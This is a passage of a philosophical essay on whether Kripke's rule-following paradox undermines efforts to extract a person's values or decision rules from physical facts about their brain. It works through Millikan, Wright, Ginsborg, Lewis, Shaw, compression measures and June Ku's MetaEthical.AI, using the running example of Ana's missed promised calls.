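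Even the new gate is an AND gate only under a convention about which voltage stands for 1. If 0 volts stands for 1 and 5 volts for 0, the new gate gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR, and the worn gate computes AND. Tucker accepts that a gate's structure does not determine which of these readings is correct. An engineer who used 0 volts for 1 would agree that the gate had changed, but would say that an OR gate had turned into an AND gate.

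### Natural selection in place of a designer

Doctors can say when a heart is failing, even though a heart, like a brain, has no blueprint. Burgess thinks the word "function" hides a difficulty here, because it can mean what a thing does or what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor wanted it to pump blood. Burgess holds that if natural hearts are merely a product of evolution, they do pump blood, but nothing makes that what they are for.

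The philosopher Ruth Millikan answers Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) by appealing to biological purposes, which she explains by natural selection. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive, and the noise did not help. So a heart that thumps loudly but pumps badly is malfunctioning, whether or not anyone intended it to pump.

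Millikan approaches Kripke's problem through purposes. *Response to Kripke* (2020), a course handout, explains that someone who follows a rule has the purpose of conforming to it, and goes wrong by failing to achieve that purpose. If every purpose had to be represented in the mind, acting on the representation would take a further purpose, and so on without end, much as each of Ana's instructions needed another to interpret it. Biological purposes end the series, because a heart can have the purpose of pumping without representing it.

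Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which chases passing females. To intercept a female, he has to turn by an amount that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Millikan says that the hoverfly has the biological purpose of conforming to the rule that relates speed to turn, since his ancestors caught females by conforming to it. He doesn't need to know the rule. A hoverfly that turns the wrong way because of a damaged nerve makes an error by this standard, even if he has turned the wrong way all his life. The standard can therefore count regular errors as errors, which the simple dispositional theory could not do.

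A selection-based account of purpose can also cover people's behavior in situations their ancestors never faced, because new purposes can derive from old ones. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that taste afterward. If selection favored the rat's learning mechanism because it steered rats away from foods that had made them ill, then this rat has the purpose of avoiding this food, even though no earlier rat had encountered it. Similarly, adding could be one of Ana's purposes, because she learned to add using abilities that selection favored.

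### What was it selected for?

A skeptic can invent a quoverfly rule that matches the hoverfly rule, except that if the female's image moves at a speed within some small range that no hoverfly has ever encountered, the male is supposed to destroy itself. This rule fits every successful chase in history. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) quote Millikan's answer, that it is "not a rule the hoverfly has as a biological purpose to follow". The match between past hoverflies' behavior and the quoverfly rule does not explain why they caught females.

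The reply depends on the word "because". The part about self-destruction never affected a chase, so it can't help explain why hoverflies survived. But no hoverfly ever applied the ordinary rule in that range of speeds either. Selection strictly supports only the part of the rule that ancestors used, so something else has to extend it to the remaining speeds. The best candidate is the fly's mechanism, since a single process probably handles all speeds and nothing in the fly responds specially to those in that range. This is a reasonable answer, though it no longer relies on history alone.

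Feser reports a related objection from Buechner. For any program that natural selection might have given us, another would have had equal survival value, and the biological facts won't decide between them. Millikan can reject many of these rivals by asking which features of a program contributed to survival. It is harder to reject rivals that describe the same contribution at different levels. When a male hoverfly darts after a thrown pebble whose image moves like a female's, it conforms perfectly to the rule about speeds and turns but fails to catch a female. According to the MIT notes, Millikan thinks the fly is supposed to follow this rule even though it sometimes leads the fly astray. So the same dart fulfills one of its purposes but not another.

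This ambiguity is harmless in a fly, because we can record both facts, but it would matter in Ana. Suppose her ancestors kept their promises because people who kept them had more allies. The purpose of her promise-keeping might then be to keep promises, to keep promises that others will find out about, or to be well thought of. If she promises a dying aunt that she will visit a grave every spring, and nobody else knows, only the first purpose requires her to go. A biologist who knew the whole history of the human species could tell us that keeping promises had won allies, but not whether Ana fails at anything by skipping the visit.

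Tiredness makes it even harder to choose between K and T. Fatigue presumably also has a function, which is to make animals rest before they harm themselves. On Thursday evening, the ability that lets Ana keep her promises and the fatigue that sends her to the sofa may both be doing what selection favored them for. Neither would then be malfunctioning, and selection did not establish which should take priority for a phone call at nine.

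### Swamp-Ana

If functions come from history, something without a history has no functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact copy of him from the swamp's molecules. Suppose this happens to Ana, and Swamp-Ana walks home, recognizes Ana's friends and adds columns of figures. By the selection standard, her heart isn't for pumping blood, so it cannot malfunction by failing to pump. Her answer of 115 to 68 + 57 is not an error, and neither is anything she does when tired.

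Millikan accepts consequences of this kind. She is offering a theory of what purposes are in the actual world, where no such creature exists, and a scientific theory may overrule what people would say about an invented case. This is a fair defense for a theory of hearts. A mechanic who found a duplicate car in the swamp might likewise say that its brakes, strictly speaking, weren't for anything, and still judge the car unsafe to drive.

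The case is more damaging for an extractor. Swamp-Ana would wince at the memory of a missed call just as Ana does, and would ask her assistant for a reminder in the same words. It's hard to believe that the assistant should help Ana keep her promises but has nothing to help Swamp-Ana with because Swamp-Ana had no great-grandparents. If Swamp-Ana has values and can fail to live up to them, then what makes this a failure is something she shares with Ana, and they do not share an evolutionary past. A defender could say that Swamp-Ana acquires purposes as she learns from her own experience, but she would already regret the call on her first morning.

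### Working urges that nobody wants

Selection favored whatever helped people's ancestors leave descendants, which can be quite different from what a person cares about. Most people crave sweet food, and the craving was probably useful when sugar was scarce. Suppose Ana craves something sweet and wishes the craving would stop. Nothing in her is malfunctioning. A method for extracting her values that discounted only malfunctions would therefore count the craving among them, just as a model that learns from behavior counts late-night scrolling as something a person values.

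Dewhurst takes a more serious example from the philosopher Justin Garson. A child in an abusive home becomes aggressive to cope with it. Later the child lives somewhere safe, where the same habits cause trouble, and is diagnosed with conduct disorder. Garson suggests that many mental disorders are like this, with a system that works well but is in the wrong environment. The child may grow into an adult who hates these outbursts and badly wants to be rid of them, and it would not help to tell this adult that the outbursts are not errors because nothing is broken.

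The standard can also count something as a malfunction when it isn't one. Suppose that parental love evolved because it led people to care for children who carried their genes. A couple who love an adopted daughter would then be using the mechanism for something other than what selection favored it for. On some ways of describing its function, their love would be a misfire, like the hoverfly's dart at the pebble, but no sensible extractor would mark it as a mistake. An extractor could mark same-sex attraction as a mistake on the same grounds, and its verdict would seem scientific. Such love may serve some other evolutionary function, but whether it counts as a mistake should not depend on finding one.

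A defender of selected functions can avoid some of this by being more specific about the mechanism. Presumably memory is for preserving information, and the capacity to plan is for getting people to do what they have decided to do. If Ana forgets a call she meant to make, her memory has failed in its function, and the extractor can count the missed call as an error without asking whether calling friends helped her ancestors. This version deals well with slips such as that of Norman's absent-minded driver, whose planning mechanism failed in its function.

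But a planning mechanism can work equally well whatever the plan, so we cannot tell from its function whether Ana settled on K or T. This version has to take her intentions as given, and Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that someone intends one thing rather than another.

Facts about malfunction can still be evidence about a person's decision rules. Suppose a blood test shows that Ana's thyroid gland is underactive, which is a malfunction by any medical standard and makes people tired. Many people would be relieved by this result and say that the illness had been keeping them from their friends, and an extractor that learned of the test could reasonably expect Ana to say so too. But she might reply that she decided years ago that small promises lapse when she is worn out, whatever the cause. Treating her thyroid would then give her fewer tired evenings, but she would still let small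 promises lapse on the ones that remained.

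## Can norms that a person or community accepts supply the standard?

Ana says she decided years ago that small promises lapse on tired evenings. A blood test can't prove her wrong, because she is appealing to a norm, a standard that people accept and judge conduct by, and a description of her thyroid or her neurons doesn't include norms. Some philosophers think Kripke's skeptic seems to win only because people look for the difference between plus and quus among facts that leave norms out. Others, including Kripke himself, stop looking for a fact that distinguishes the two and ask what people's norms allow them to say about one another.

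### What the neighbors will accept

The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein keeps the skeptic's claim that no fact about Ana makes it true that she means plus, but gives conditions under which people are entitled to say that she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, her answers must agree with the community's in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and her wrong answers must not often be bizarre. If she gives 115 for 68 + 57, her neighbors can see that she forgot to carry and will still treat her as someone who adds. If she keeps giving answers like 5, they will stop. Judging people this way is useful because a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the same way.

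Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, compares this solution with David Hume's view that people who call an act morally wrong are expressing a feeling about it rather than reporting a fact. In the same way, neighbors who say that Ana means plus are accepting her as someone whose sums they can rely on.

Kripke thinks talk about what someone means makes sense only when there is a community. If we look at one person alone, he says, nothing entitles us to say that she should have answered differently from how she was inclined to answer. Boghossian replies that we can write a test that mentions nobody else. For example, we may say that Ana means addition if she has given the sum for most of the questions she has been asked so far. He adds that Kripke's solution only describes how people talk about meaning, so it could show at most that our own language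 depends on a community, not that every possible language must.

Wright has a more serious objection. Whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is, so if there is no fact about what "it is raining" means, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether it is true. The same goes for every other statement, including the skeptic's conclusion. The skeptic can also ask what made it true that the neighbors applied one test for "Ana means plus" yesterday and not some quus-like variant.

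Even if these objections have answers, Kripke's solution offers little help in finding a person's rule by examining her brain. An observer with a complete physical description of Ana could predict every answer she would give. With a description of her neighbors too, the observer could predict that they would say she means plus. But on Kripke's solution, no further fact about Ana makes the neighbors right or wrong.

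Applying the same test to values would give odd results. Suppose Ana counts as valuing her promises if she mostly keeps them and her neighbors accept her excuses when she doesn't. Her town accepts "I was worn out" as an excuse, but the next town doesn't. If she was too worn out last Thursday to make a call she had promised a friend, moving to the next town would turn that excused lapse into a failure, without any change in her brain. The town's standard may be a reasonable way to decide what she owes her friend, but it is a strange way to find out what she cares about.

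Reiland suggests that someone who speaks a public language makes herself subject to its rules, even if she is mistaken about what they are. A person who calls beeches "elm" is therefore wrong by the rules of English, whatever her own habits. Promising seems to work the same way. When Ana says "I promise", she takes on whatever obligations people attach to those words, including any she has misunderstood. But the rules of promising determine only what she has to do to keep her word, and a person can know them perfectly without caring about them.

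The community's test also fails when everyone makes the same error. If nobody in town carries the one when adding, everyone will answer 28 to 19 + 19, as Smith does, and accept him as someone who adds. The sum is still 38, since Kripke's skeptic does not question arithmetic, but nobody in town will be in a position to say that Smith got it wrong. The townspeople could discover the error by counting marbles, but it is less clear what they could check if they all believed that a good parent beats a disobedient child. The first parent to object would fail the town's test for understanding what good parents do until enough neighbors agreed with the objection.

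### Seeing that an answer fits

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg starts from an individual, a child who has learned to count by twos by copying adults. The child counts up to 40 and goes on with 42, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may not be able to explain that she was adding two, or even to say what 40 plus 2 is, but she is surprised by the question and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks the child is entitled to insist. The child takes 42 to fit what she said before, and she need not have first grasped a rule that requires it. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

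A child and a parrot can both learn to say "green" when they see green things, and both will go on to say it of new ones. Ginsborg explains both responses by training and natural tendencies, but the child also regards her response as appropriate. On Ginsborg's account, Ana means plus if she is disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to regard it as appropriate in light of her earlier answers. If she forgets to carry and says 115, her answer is a mistake because it is not the one she was disposed to regard as appropriate.

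Applied to promises, this idea distinguishes two cases. On some Thursdays, Ana lies on the sofa thinking that she ought to be on the phone. Staying there is then a mistake by her own standard, much as 115 is. On other Thursdays, she thinks staying there is perfectly all right, so on this account she makes no mistake, at least if we go by her attitude at the time. An extractor that recorded only whether she made the call would miss this difference.

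The account is less helpful in the case of Smith, who regards 28 as fitting and would be surprised to be told otherwise. In her paper, Ginsborg assumes that the finitude and error problems have solutions and concentrates on the normativity problem. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) argues that her answer to the finitude problem is inadequate.

A skeptic can also ask what makes it true that the child takes 42 to be correct rather than "quorrect", which is the same as correct until some future date and different afterward. Ginsborg replies that the idea of appropriateness is a special case, because people don't seem to acquire it by generalizing from earlier uses of a word. Reiland thinks this reply needs more support.

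Ginsborg also considers a child to whom 43 seems as obvious after 40 as 42 does to most children. She denies that the two children's claims are equally good. In her view, our own sense that 42 fits outweighs any theoretical reason for treating them alike, even though no neutral principle could settle the dispute. This is persuasive for counting, but it means that a complete physical description of the two children would not show an observer which of them was continuing the series properly. The description would include what each was disposed to say and perhaps whatever in the brain distinguishes a child from a parrot. But Ginsborg treats the attitude of finding a response appropriate as basic, so the observer could not derive it from the rest of the description. To see that 42 fits, the observer would have to share our way of continuing the series.

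That is a problem for value extraction, because observers don't all extend values to new cases in the same way. A designer who has never missed a call might find it as obvious that Ana should phone at nine as that 42 follows 40, while a nurse who works double shifts might find the opposite obvious.

### Knowing one's own intentions

Wright thinks the skeptic wins only by making Ana work out what she meant from other facts. As a comparison, he imagines a skeptic who doubts that Wright saw rain yesterday. This skeptic lets him cite damp ground, newspaper reports and his present impressions of the past, but not his memory of seeing the rain, because that would take for granted what is in question. None of the permitted evidence proves that Wright saw rain, and the same reasoning would show that nobody ever perceives anything. The mistake is to assume that Wright must infer what he saw when he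 can remember it. Similarly, if Ana knows what she means without inferring it, she can answer Kripke's skeptic by remembering what she meant.

Wright uses intention as a model for this. A landowner may intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses. His intention covers endlessly many possible trespassers, though he has not thought about each of them. He doesn't find out what he intends by studying his recent thoughts, and it would be odd to ask him how he knows. Wright admits that the ordinary notion of intention may be incoherent, but he thinks the skeptic has not shown that it is.

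In later work, Wright tried to explain this authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he proposed that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends. By contrast, a careful measurement of a table only discovers its length, which would be the same if nobody measured it. As the notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* explain, if we had learned from experience that best judgments match intentions, we could imagine a best judgment that was wrong. We would then be imagining the intention as settled independently of the judgment, so Wright needs the match to hold because of what intention is.

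This would make an extractor's job much easier, because it could learn Ana's intentions from her judgments about them. But it would still have to identify those judgments. If a pattern in Ana's brain is the judgment "I intend to call my friend", Kripke's skeptic will ask what makes it a judgment about calling. Wright takes the notion of judgment as primitive, so a physical description alone would not be enough to identify her judgments. The extractor would also need to know when Ana's judgment is at its best. If that requires her not to be deceiving herself, it is hard to see how the extractor could check without already knowing what she intends.

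A person's authority about their own intentions also doesn't extend easily to their values. A man may sincerely say that he doesn't care about promotion and then be miserable for a month when a colleague gets the job. His friends would reasonably treat his misery as better evidence of what he values than his statement.

### Meaning as a basic fact

Kripke called it desperate to treat meaning plus as a state that does not reduce to anything else, but several philosophers have defended such views. John McDowell traces the paradox to the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can fit some things and not others. On that assumption, each interpretation needs another, as Ana's instructions for counting did. McDowell rejects the assumption and holds that someone brought up in the practice of adding can understand "+" without interpreting it. He thinks we should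 not expect more basic facts about noises and feelings to underlie that understanding.

Boghossian thinks the contents of thoughts are irreducible, but finds this implausible for the meanings of words. He later used the finitude problem to argue that if there are determinate facts about meaning, they do not even supervene on facts of other kinds. One set of facts supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. On this view, two people could be alike in every other respect and still mean different things by "+". Other defenders of irreducible meaning do not go this far.

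If meaning supervenes on the physical facts, a complete physical description of Ana settles what she means, though Soames suspects that nobody could derive her meaning from it. If Boghossian is right, the description does not settle what she means. Either way, Ana's friend could know what she means by talking to her, because the friend shares her language and does not have to decode the sounds. An extractor might do the same if it could talk with Ana, but it would then rely on a shared practice of understanding people rather than on reading her brain.

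Ginsborg objects that defenders of this view have trouble explaining why what people mean is so closely connected to what they do. If the fact that Ana means plus is basic and separate from her dispositions, it is puzzling that people who mean plus so reliably answer 125. The view may still be true, but it gives no method for finding out which basic facts are true of a person.

### Does meaning involve an "ought"?

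Some critics reply that Kripke was wrong to ask for an "ought". *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* summarizes their arguments. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss hold that "correct" need not prescribe anything, since it may only describe what a word is true of. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that the supposed requirements of meaning are requirements to speak the truth, which apply only to speakers who want to speak truthfully or to communicate.

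*How Meaning Might Be Normative* distinguishes correct application, which is a matter of truth, from correct use more generally. Suppose a smuggler falsely tells a customs officer that there are no cigars in the trunk. He applies his words incorrectly and may be doing something wrong, but he doesn't misunderstand them. His lie depends on his meaning the same by "cigars" as the officer does.

Boghossian has since agreed with the critics that claims about correctness do not by themselves imply what anyone ought, subjectively, to do. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, takes a middle position. She thinks statements about meaning have only conditional implications for what people should do, but that these implications are essential to meaning. Ginsborg keeps only a very weak "ought". She holds that Ana's meaning addition today puts her under no obligation tomorrow, but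 does allow us to count her answers as correct or mistaken.

The critics seem right that words do not bind speakers as promises do, and Chomsky took a similar view of grammar. But this removes only one of the skeptic's demands. Papic, in *Kripke, the Normativity of Meaning, and Categorical Norms*, points out that if normativity is only a matter of having correctness conditions, then explaining what fixes those conditions also meets the normative challenge. The finitude and error problems remain, so we would still need to know what makes 28 a mistake for Smith.

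The critics' conditional "ought" does not help an extractor much. If Ana wants people to understand her sums, she should say 125, and nobody doubts that she wants this. If she wants to keep her promise, she should make the call. But the extractor is trying to discover whether, at nine on Thursday, she wants to keep it, or would want to if she were less tired.

### Which Ana has the last word?

Suppose Ana missed a call last Thursday. When she is rested at noon, she considers this a lapse, but when she is tired at nine, she defends it. Her judgments still differ after the extractor reminds her at each hour how things look to her at the other.

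Ginsborg's account gives different verdicts at different times, since at noon Ana takes calling to be appropriate and at nine she takes staying on the sofa to be. On Wright's account, she may be right both that at noon she intended to call even if she was tired and that by nine she no longer intended to call. If she changed her mind, she did nothing wrong by her own standards. If she still held to the noon intention and tiredness got in the way, she failed. We can't determine which happened from her authority about what she intends at each hour.

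The extractor might therefore look for a norm that Ana accepts about her own judgments. At noon, she accepts that her rested judgment should govern her evenings. At nine, she accepts that the person who has to make the call should decide. If the extractor asks her which norm should prevail, her answer will also depend on the hour, since rested Ana will favor the noon norm and tired Ana the evening one. Asking whose answer should count will again produce two answers, and so on without end. June Ku's proposal gives a role to higher-order criteria, by which people judge their own ways of deciding, but these would not help if Ana's criteria also changed with the hour.

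Boghossian describes a similar regress in following any rule. Suppose someone has a rule to answer every email immediately. To apply it, he must notice that a new email has arrived and infer that he must answer it. But if inferring also requires following a rule, he needs another inference to apply that rule, and so on, and he will never answer the email. Boghossian suggests that we may have to accept that people can follow rules without inferring what the rules require. Perhaps endorsement also has to end in a judgment that Ana accepts without needing a further judgment to approve it.

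This would solve the problem if Ana's endorsements all agreed on which of her judgments should count. Someone who insists at midnight that he is fit to drive may still agree that drunk people are bad judges of this. If tired Ana says, "Don't ask me now, ask me in the morning," then she and rested Ana both give rested Ana the last word. The extractor can follow them both without proving that the morning is a better time to judge. Her judgment at night could have the last word instead, if Ana says at noon that she trusts herself to decide on the night.

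If Ana treats her judgment as final at both noon and nine, the extractor could look for another norm that she always accepts. She might agree, whenever asked, that people should hear both sides before they decide. But if she has heard both sides at both hours and still disagrees with herself, her own norms may not settle which judgment to use. The extractor could then go by what seems obvious to its designers, as Ginsborg does with 42, or by what Ana's neighbors would accept, but either standard would come from outside Ana. There might still be a basic fact about which judgment is truly hers, but nobody has said how to find it.

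Even then, the two might both be glad if Ana promised fewer calls, since rested Ana dislikes missing them and tired Ana dislikes making them. An assistant that doesn't know whether her rule is K or T could still suggest, at noon on Thursday, that she tell her friend she will call at the weekend.

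## Do simplicity and charity pick out the right algorithm?

Many people first object that nobody would mean anything as contrived as quus. Unlike addition, which treats all numbers alike, quus needs an extra condition involving 57 and 5, and nothing in Ana's life explains either number. If two accounts fit everything she does, perhaps the simpler one is true of her, or the one that makes her more reasonable. An extractor could then choose between K (keep promises) and T (keep promises unless tired) without deciding whether to defer to Ana at noon or Ana at nine o'clock.

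### Worse by a disjunction

The best-known defense of this idea is David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Lewis holds that some properties mark real similarities among things and that others do so less or not at all. He calls the former natural and treats naturalness as a matter of degree. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne illustrate his view by comparing the property of being negatively charged with the much less natural property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. They add that some philosophers have embraced this way of talking, while others think it has harmed metaphysics.

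Lewis needs naturalness because he thinks that an interpretation of someone's mind can fit all their conduct and still be absurd. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.9 and a desirability score of 10 to a world in which her friend is content, and a probability of 0.1 and a score of −10 to a world in which the friend hides lifelong misery perfectly. She would see and do exactly the same things in both worlds, so only the average score, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, affects her choices. If we swap the two worlds, so that hidden misery gets the 0.9 and the 10, the average is still 8 and Ana makes the same choices. But on this interpretation, she is nearly sure that her friend is miserable and is pleased about it.

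Lewis admits that this picture of the mind leaves a lot out, but he doubts that a fuller one would remove the problem. He concludes that a correct interpretation of a person must also satisfy principles of charity, which call for attitudes that would be reasonable given the life that person has lived. These principles allow for mistakes, since a person who has lived among deceivers may reasonably believe falsehoods. They also favor natural contents. For example, they attribute to people a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

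Lewis applies this to Kripke's puzzle. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means starting to do something different. Nothing in Ana amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so she intends to add. Lewis thinks this naive answer is correct, provided that the similarity among sums is a real feature of the world. Neither adding nor quadding is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction". A person could still intend to quadd, perhaps to tease philosophers, but would have to say or think something that made adding a poor fit. Ana has not, so on Lewis's view she intends to add by default, even though the skeptic was right that nothing in her favors plus.

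T is K with an exception, so T is worse by a disjunction too. By default, Ana has K, and she has T only if she has gone out of her way to adopt it, for example by telling her friends that small promises lapse when she is worn out. Most people would judge her in much the same way. Her missed calls also matter, because Lewis holds that an intention to do something must typically cause the person to do it. He says there must be some trade-off between naturalness and fit, but he does not say how many missed calls outweigh one disjunction.

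The default also seems too strict. By that default, "keep promises unless seriously ill" is worse than "keep promises" because it adds a disjunction, but almost everyone who takes promises seriously has the rule with the exception, often without having put it into words. Lewis could reasonably answer that these people are disposed to excuse a friend who is in the hospital, and that this is evidence for the exception. But then the default matters little once we know someone's dispositions well.

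### Objections from Kripke, Wright and Boghossian

Kripke had considered an appeal to simplicity and rejected it. He allows that a Martian might find quus simpler than plus, but his main objection is that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only if we already understand what they state. A locksmith can try the likeliest combinations first because the safe has a combination to find. But if no fact makes it true that Ana means plus, the simplicity of the plus hypothesis can't make it true either.

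This is a good objection to using simplicity as evidence, but Lewis does not use it that way. For him, part of what makes it true that Ana intends to add is that the best interpretation of her assigns her that intention, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation best. He thinks that if all contents were equally eligible, the problem of interpretation would have no solution.

Wright (1984) compares Kripke's skeptic with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date and blue afterward. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects them to stay green, and it is hard to explain why this expectation is rational. Wright says that if Ana's finite past gave us no reason to prefer plus to its rivals, Goodman's riddle would have no solution either. So the skeptic has not proved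 anything unless we give up on solving Goodman's riddle.

But Wright does not think this answers the skeptic, because he thinks Ana knows what she meant without inferring it from her old sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends the objection to Lewis. For him, simplicity and naturalness are objective, like the structure of the world, and a speaker has no special authority about them. But we normally accept what people say they mean unless we have a reason to doubt it, and it is unclear why we should accept it if naturalness settles what they mean.

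Wright's point about inference does not count against an extractor, which isn't Ana and has to infer her rule from something, but the point about authority does. If naturalness helps to fix what Ana values, she could be as wrong about her values as people have been about chemistry, and an extractor with a better theory of properties could overrule her.

Boghossian, quoted in the entry, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties in scientific laws. Values raise the same difficulty. People make promises by speaking, signing and nodding, so a definition of promise-keeping in the terms of physics would be extremely long. If a shorter physical definition makes a rule more natural, a rule about falling asleep might be far more natural than any rule about promises.

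### The most regular way to go on

James Shaw keeps Lewis's naive answer without the metaphysics. He set out his view in a 2023 book, and *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) collects responses from three critics and his replies. Shaw starts with a core of sums that Ana did in good circumstances, such as 55 + 56 = 111 and 56 + 56 = 112. One way to continue them begins 57 + 56 = 113, 57 + 57 = 114, and another begins 57 + 56 = 5, 57 + 57 = 5. On Shaw's view, Ana means addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the core.

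Shaw uses "regular" in the sense a schoolchild would, so no discovery in physics could show that Ana meant quus. He also denies that he is assuming what he should explain. The tides and seasons would follow more or less regular patterns even if nobody existed to mean anything, so facts about regularity are not facts about meaning.

One of his examples supports him. Suppose a doctor convinces you that a brain injury has made you confuse "+" with "×", even in memory, and that most of your past answers to "+" questions were products. You would probably accept that you used to mean multiplication, and that 3,876 is the answer to "68 + 57" that fits your old usage.

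Hannah Ginsborg replies, in the symposium, that the skeptic could grant all this and still ask whether Ana meant to continue in the most "quuniform" way, which is uniform for numbers below 57 and not above. Shaw answers that this is a demand for justification, whereas he is explaining what meaning consists in. Olivia Sultanescu (2023), in a review of *Wittgenstein on Rules*, argues that we can see a string of Ana's marks as the beginning of a function only if we already take them to stand for numbers. If so, Shaw again faces the charge of begging the question, because the skeptic asks how marks come to stand for anything.

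An extractor can set Sultanescu's objection aside because it takes its own language for granted. Shaw's core, which contains Ana's "clearly good" answers, gives it more trouble. If an answer is good when the person gives it while rested and attentive, then Smith's 28 for 19 + 19 belongs to Smith's core, and adding without carrying continues that core with perfect regularity. If we reject 28 because it isn't the sum, we have assumed that Smith means addition.

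Shaw also answers Wright's point about authority, which Alexander Miller raises against him. A child who has learned the even numbers goes from 64 to 66 without consulting any dispositions, although dispositions help to make it true that the child means even by "even". If the child called 66 even but firmly denied that it counts as even in the child's own sense of the word, we would conclude that the child doesn't yet understand "mean". So anyone who has mastered the word "mean" will usually be right about what they mean, without any inference. This argument is persuasive for words but does not carry over to values, because the man who said he didn't care about promotion understood the word "care" and was still wrong about himself.

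### Counting bits

Computer scientists can measure simplicity by description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest description of something. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To compare two rules for Ana's sums, we add the length of each rule to the length of the corrections we need to recover her actual answers, and prefer the smaller total.

Suppose that Ana has done 1,000 sums and got 20 wrong, with no pattern to the errors. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying which 20 sums she got wrong takes about 138 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 20 sums from 1,000. Her wrong answers take another 140 bits, at about 7 bits each for numbers below 128. Describing her results as addition with these exceptions therefore takes about 278 bits, plus the bits needed to state the addition rule. This is far fewer than the 7,000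 bits needed to list all 1,000 answers without a rule.

Quus does worse than addition here. Its extra condition takes bits to state but removes no exceptions, because Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Those extra bits are the penalty for Lewis's disjunction.

We could write the 20 exceptions into the rule itself for the same 138 bits, so we can't tell from the total alone whether they are errors, but we can tell from the next 1,000 sums. The old exceptions don't help predict new errors, and if Ana meets one of the old sums again and gets it right, the rule that contains the exception needs a further correction. "Addition, with errors in 2 percent of cases" remains true of her, and correcting it takes about 141 bits per 1,000 sums. So it is reasonable to treat scattered errors as noise.

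Now suppose that Ana's 20 wrong answers came on exactly the sums that needed carrying and that she did after nine in the evening, and that she dropped the carried 1 each time. Suppose also, for illustration, that a clause describing this pattern takes 30 bits. The clause replaces the 138-bit list and also predicts the wrong answers, which saves the other 140 bits. The shortest description of Ana now includes the clause, so what looked like an error is now part of her rule.

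Compression therefore treats random errors as noise and systematic errors, including every stable bias, as part of the person's decision algorithm. It classifies a typical slip correctly, but like the simple dispositional theory, it makes 28 the right answer for Smith. A single additional error can also change how earlier ones are classified. Listing three errors among 1,000 sums takes about 27 bits and listing four takes about 35, ignoring the bits needed to record the wrong answers. If a 30-bit clause could describe Ana's evening errors, the first three would count as slips, but a fourth would make all four part of her rule.

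The same arithmetic applies to her promises. If the lapses all fall on tired evenings, T beats K with a list of exceptions. But K with the added claim that tiredness stops Ana from carrying it out needs about the same clause as T, only in a different place, so the two descriptions are about equally long. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved a theorem about this kind of difficulty.)

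Compression works much better on a record of Ana's whole life than on a list of her kept and broken promises, because the wider record can break the tie. Suppose tiredness also spoils three other things she does, such as cooking rice. Covering these and the missed calls with four separate clauses of 30 bits each would take 120 bits, while one general clause saying that tiredness spoils her plans might take 40. Since the general clause already covers the missed calls, T's exception adds length without explaining anything more. But if Ana has told her friends that small promises lapse when she is worn out, K doesn't explain why she said so, and T may be shorter again.

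The result also depends on the language in which the rules are described. Kripke's Martian might have a short word for quus and another for whatever turns quus into addition, and in that language addition would be the longer rule. Switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. But a manual could easily be longer than 30 bits, and then the choice of language could determine whether a modest pattern of lapses counts as part of Ana's rule. Miller notes that Kripke, in a footnote to his book, rejected a notion of simplicity from computer science, and that Shaw thinks it fails for much the same reason as Lewis's naturalness, because people ignore it when they ordinarily talk about meaning.

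### Ku's recipe

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a project that Ku presented between 2019 and 2021, combines compression with charity. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it, and asks which decision algorithm each brain carries out. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), lists what the algorithm should satisfy:

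- A mapping must connect brain states to the states of the algorithm exactly.
- The algorithm should greatly compress the description of how one brain state causes the next.
- Its probabilities should be coherent, including with the causal models it represents.
- It should be instrumentally rational, which means that it chooses good means to its ends. This applies both to its ordinary goals and to its higher-order goals, which concern what to value and how to decide.
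- It should be ambitious and explain as much of the brain as possible.

The exactness condition resembles Chalmers's account of implementation. From any brain state, we can let the brain run and then translate the outcome into a decision, or we can translate the brain state first and then run the algorithm. The outline requires that both routes "always arrive at the same result". If *B* is one step of the brain, *D* one step of the algorithm and *f* the translation, the condition is that *f*(*B*(*s*)) = *D*(*f*(*s*)) for every brain state *s* that *f* covers.

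This leaves little room for a slip. Take Norman's driver, who means to turn off for the fish store and drives home out of habit. If *f* translates the driver's brain state just before the turning as "wants fish, knows the way", the algorithm will output a turn, but the brain steers straight on, and the two routes disagree. There are several ways to make them agree:

- We can enlarge the algorithm with a rule that habit wins when the plan is weak, as the old lamp's machine came to treat cold pulls as a separate input. The slip is then a correct output.
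- We can say that for a moment the driver wanted to go home, which keeps the algorithm rational but attributes to the driver a wish that nobody would recognize.
- We can leave that moment out of the mapping, at some cost in ambition.
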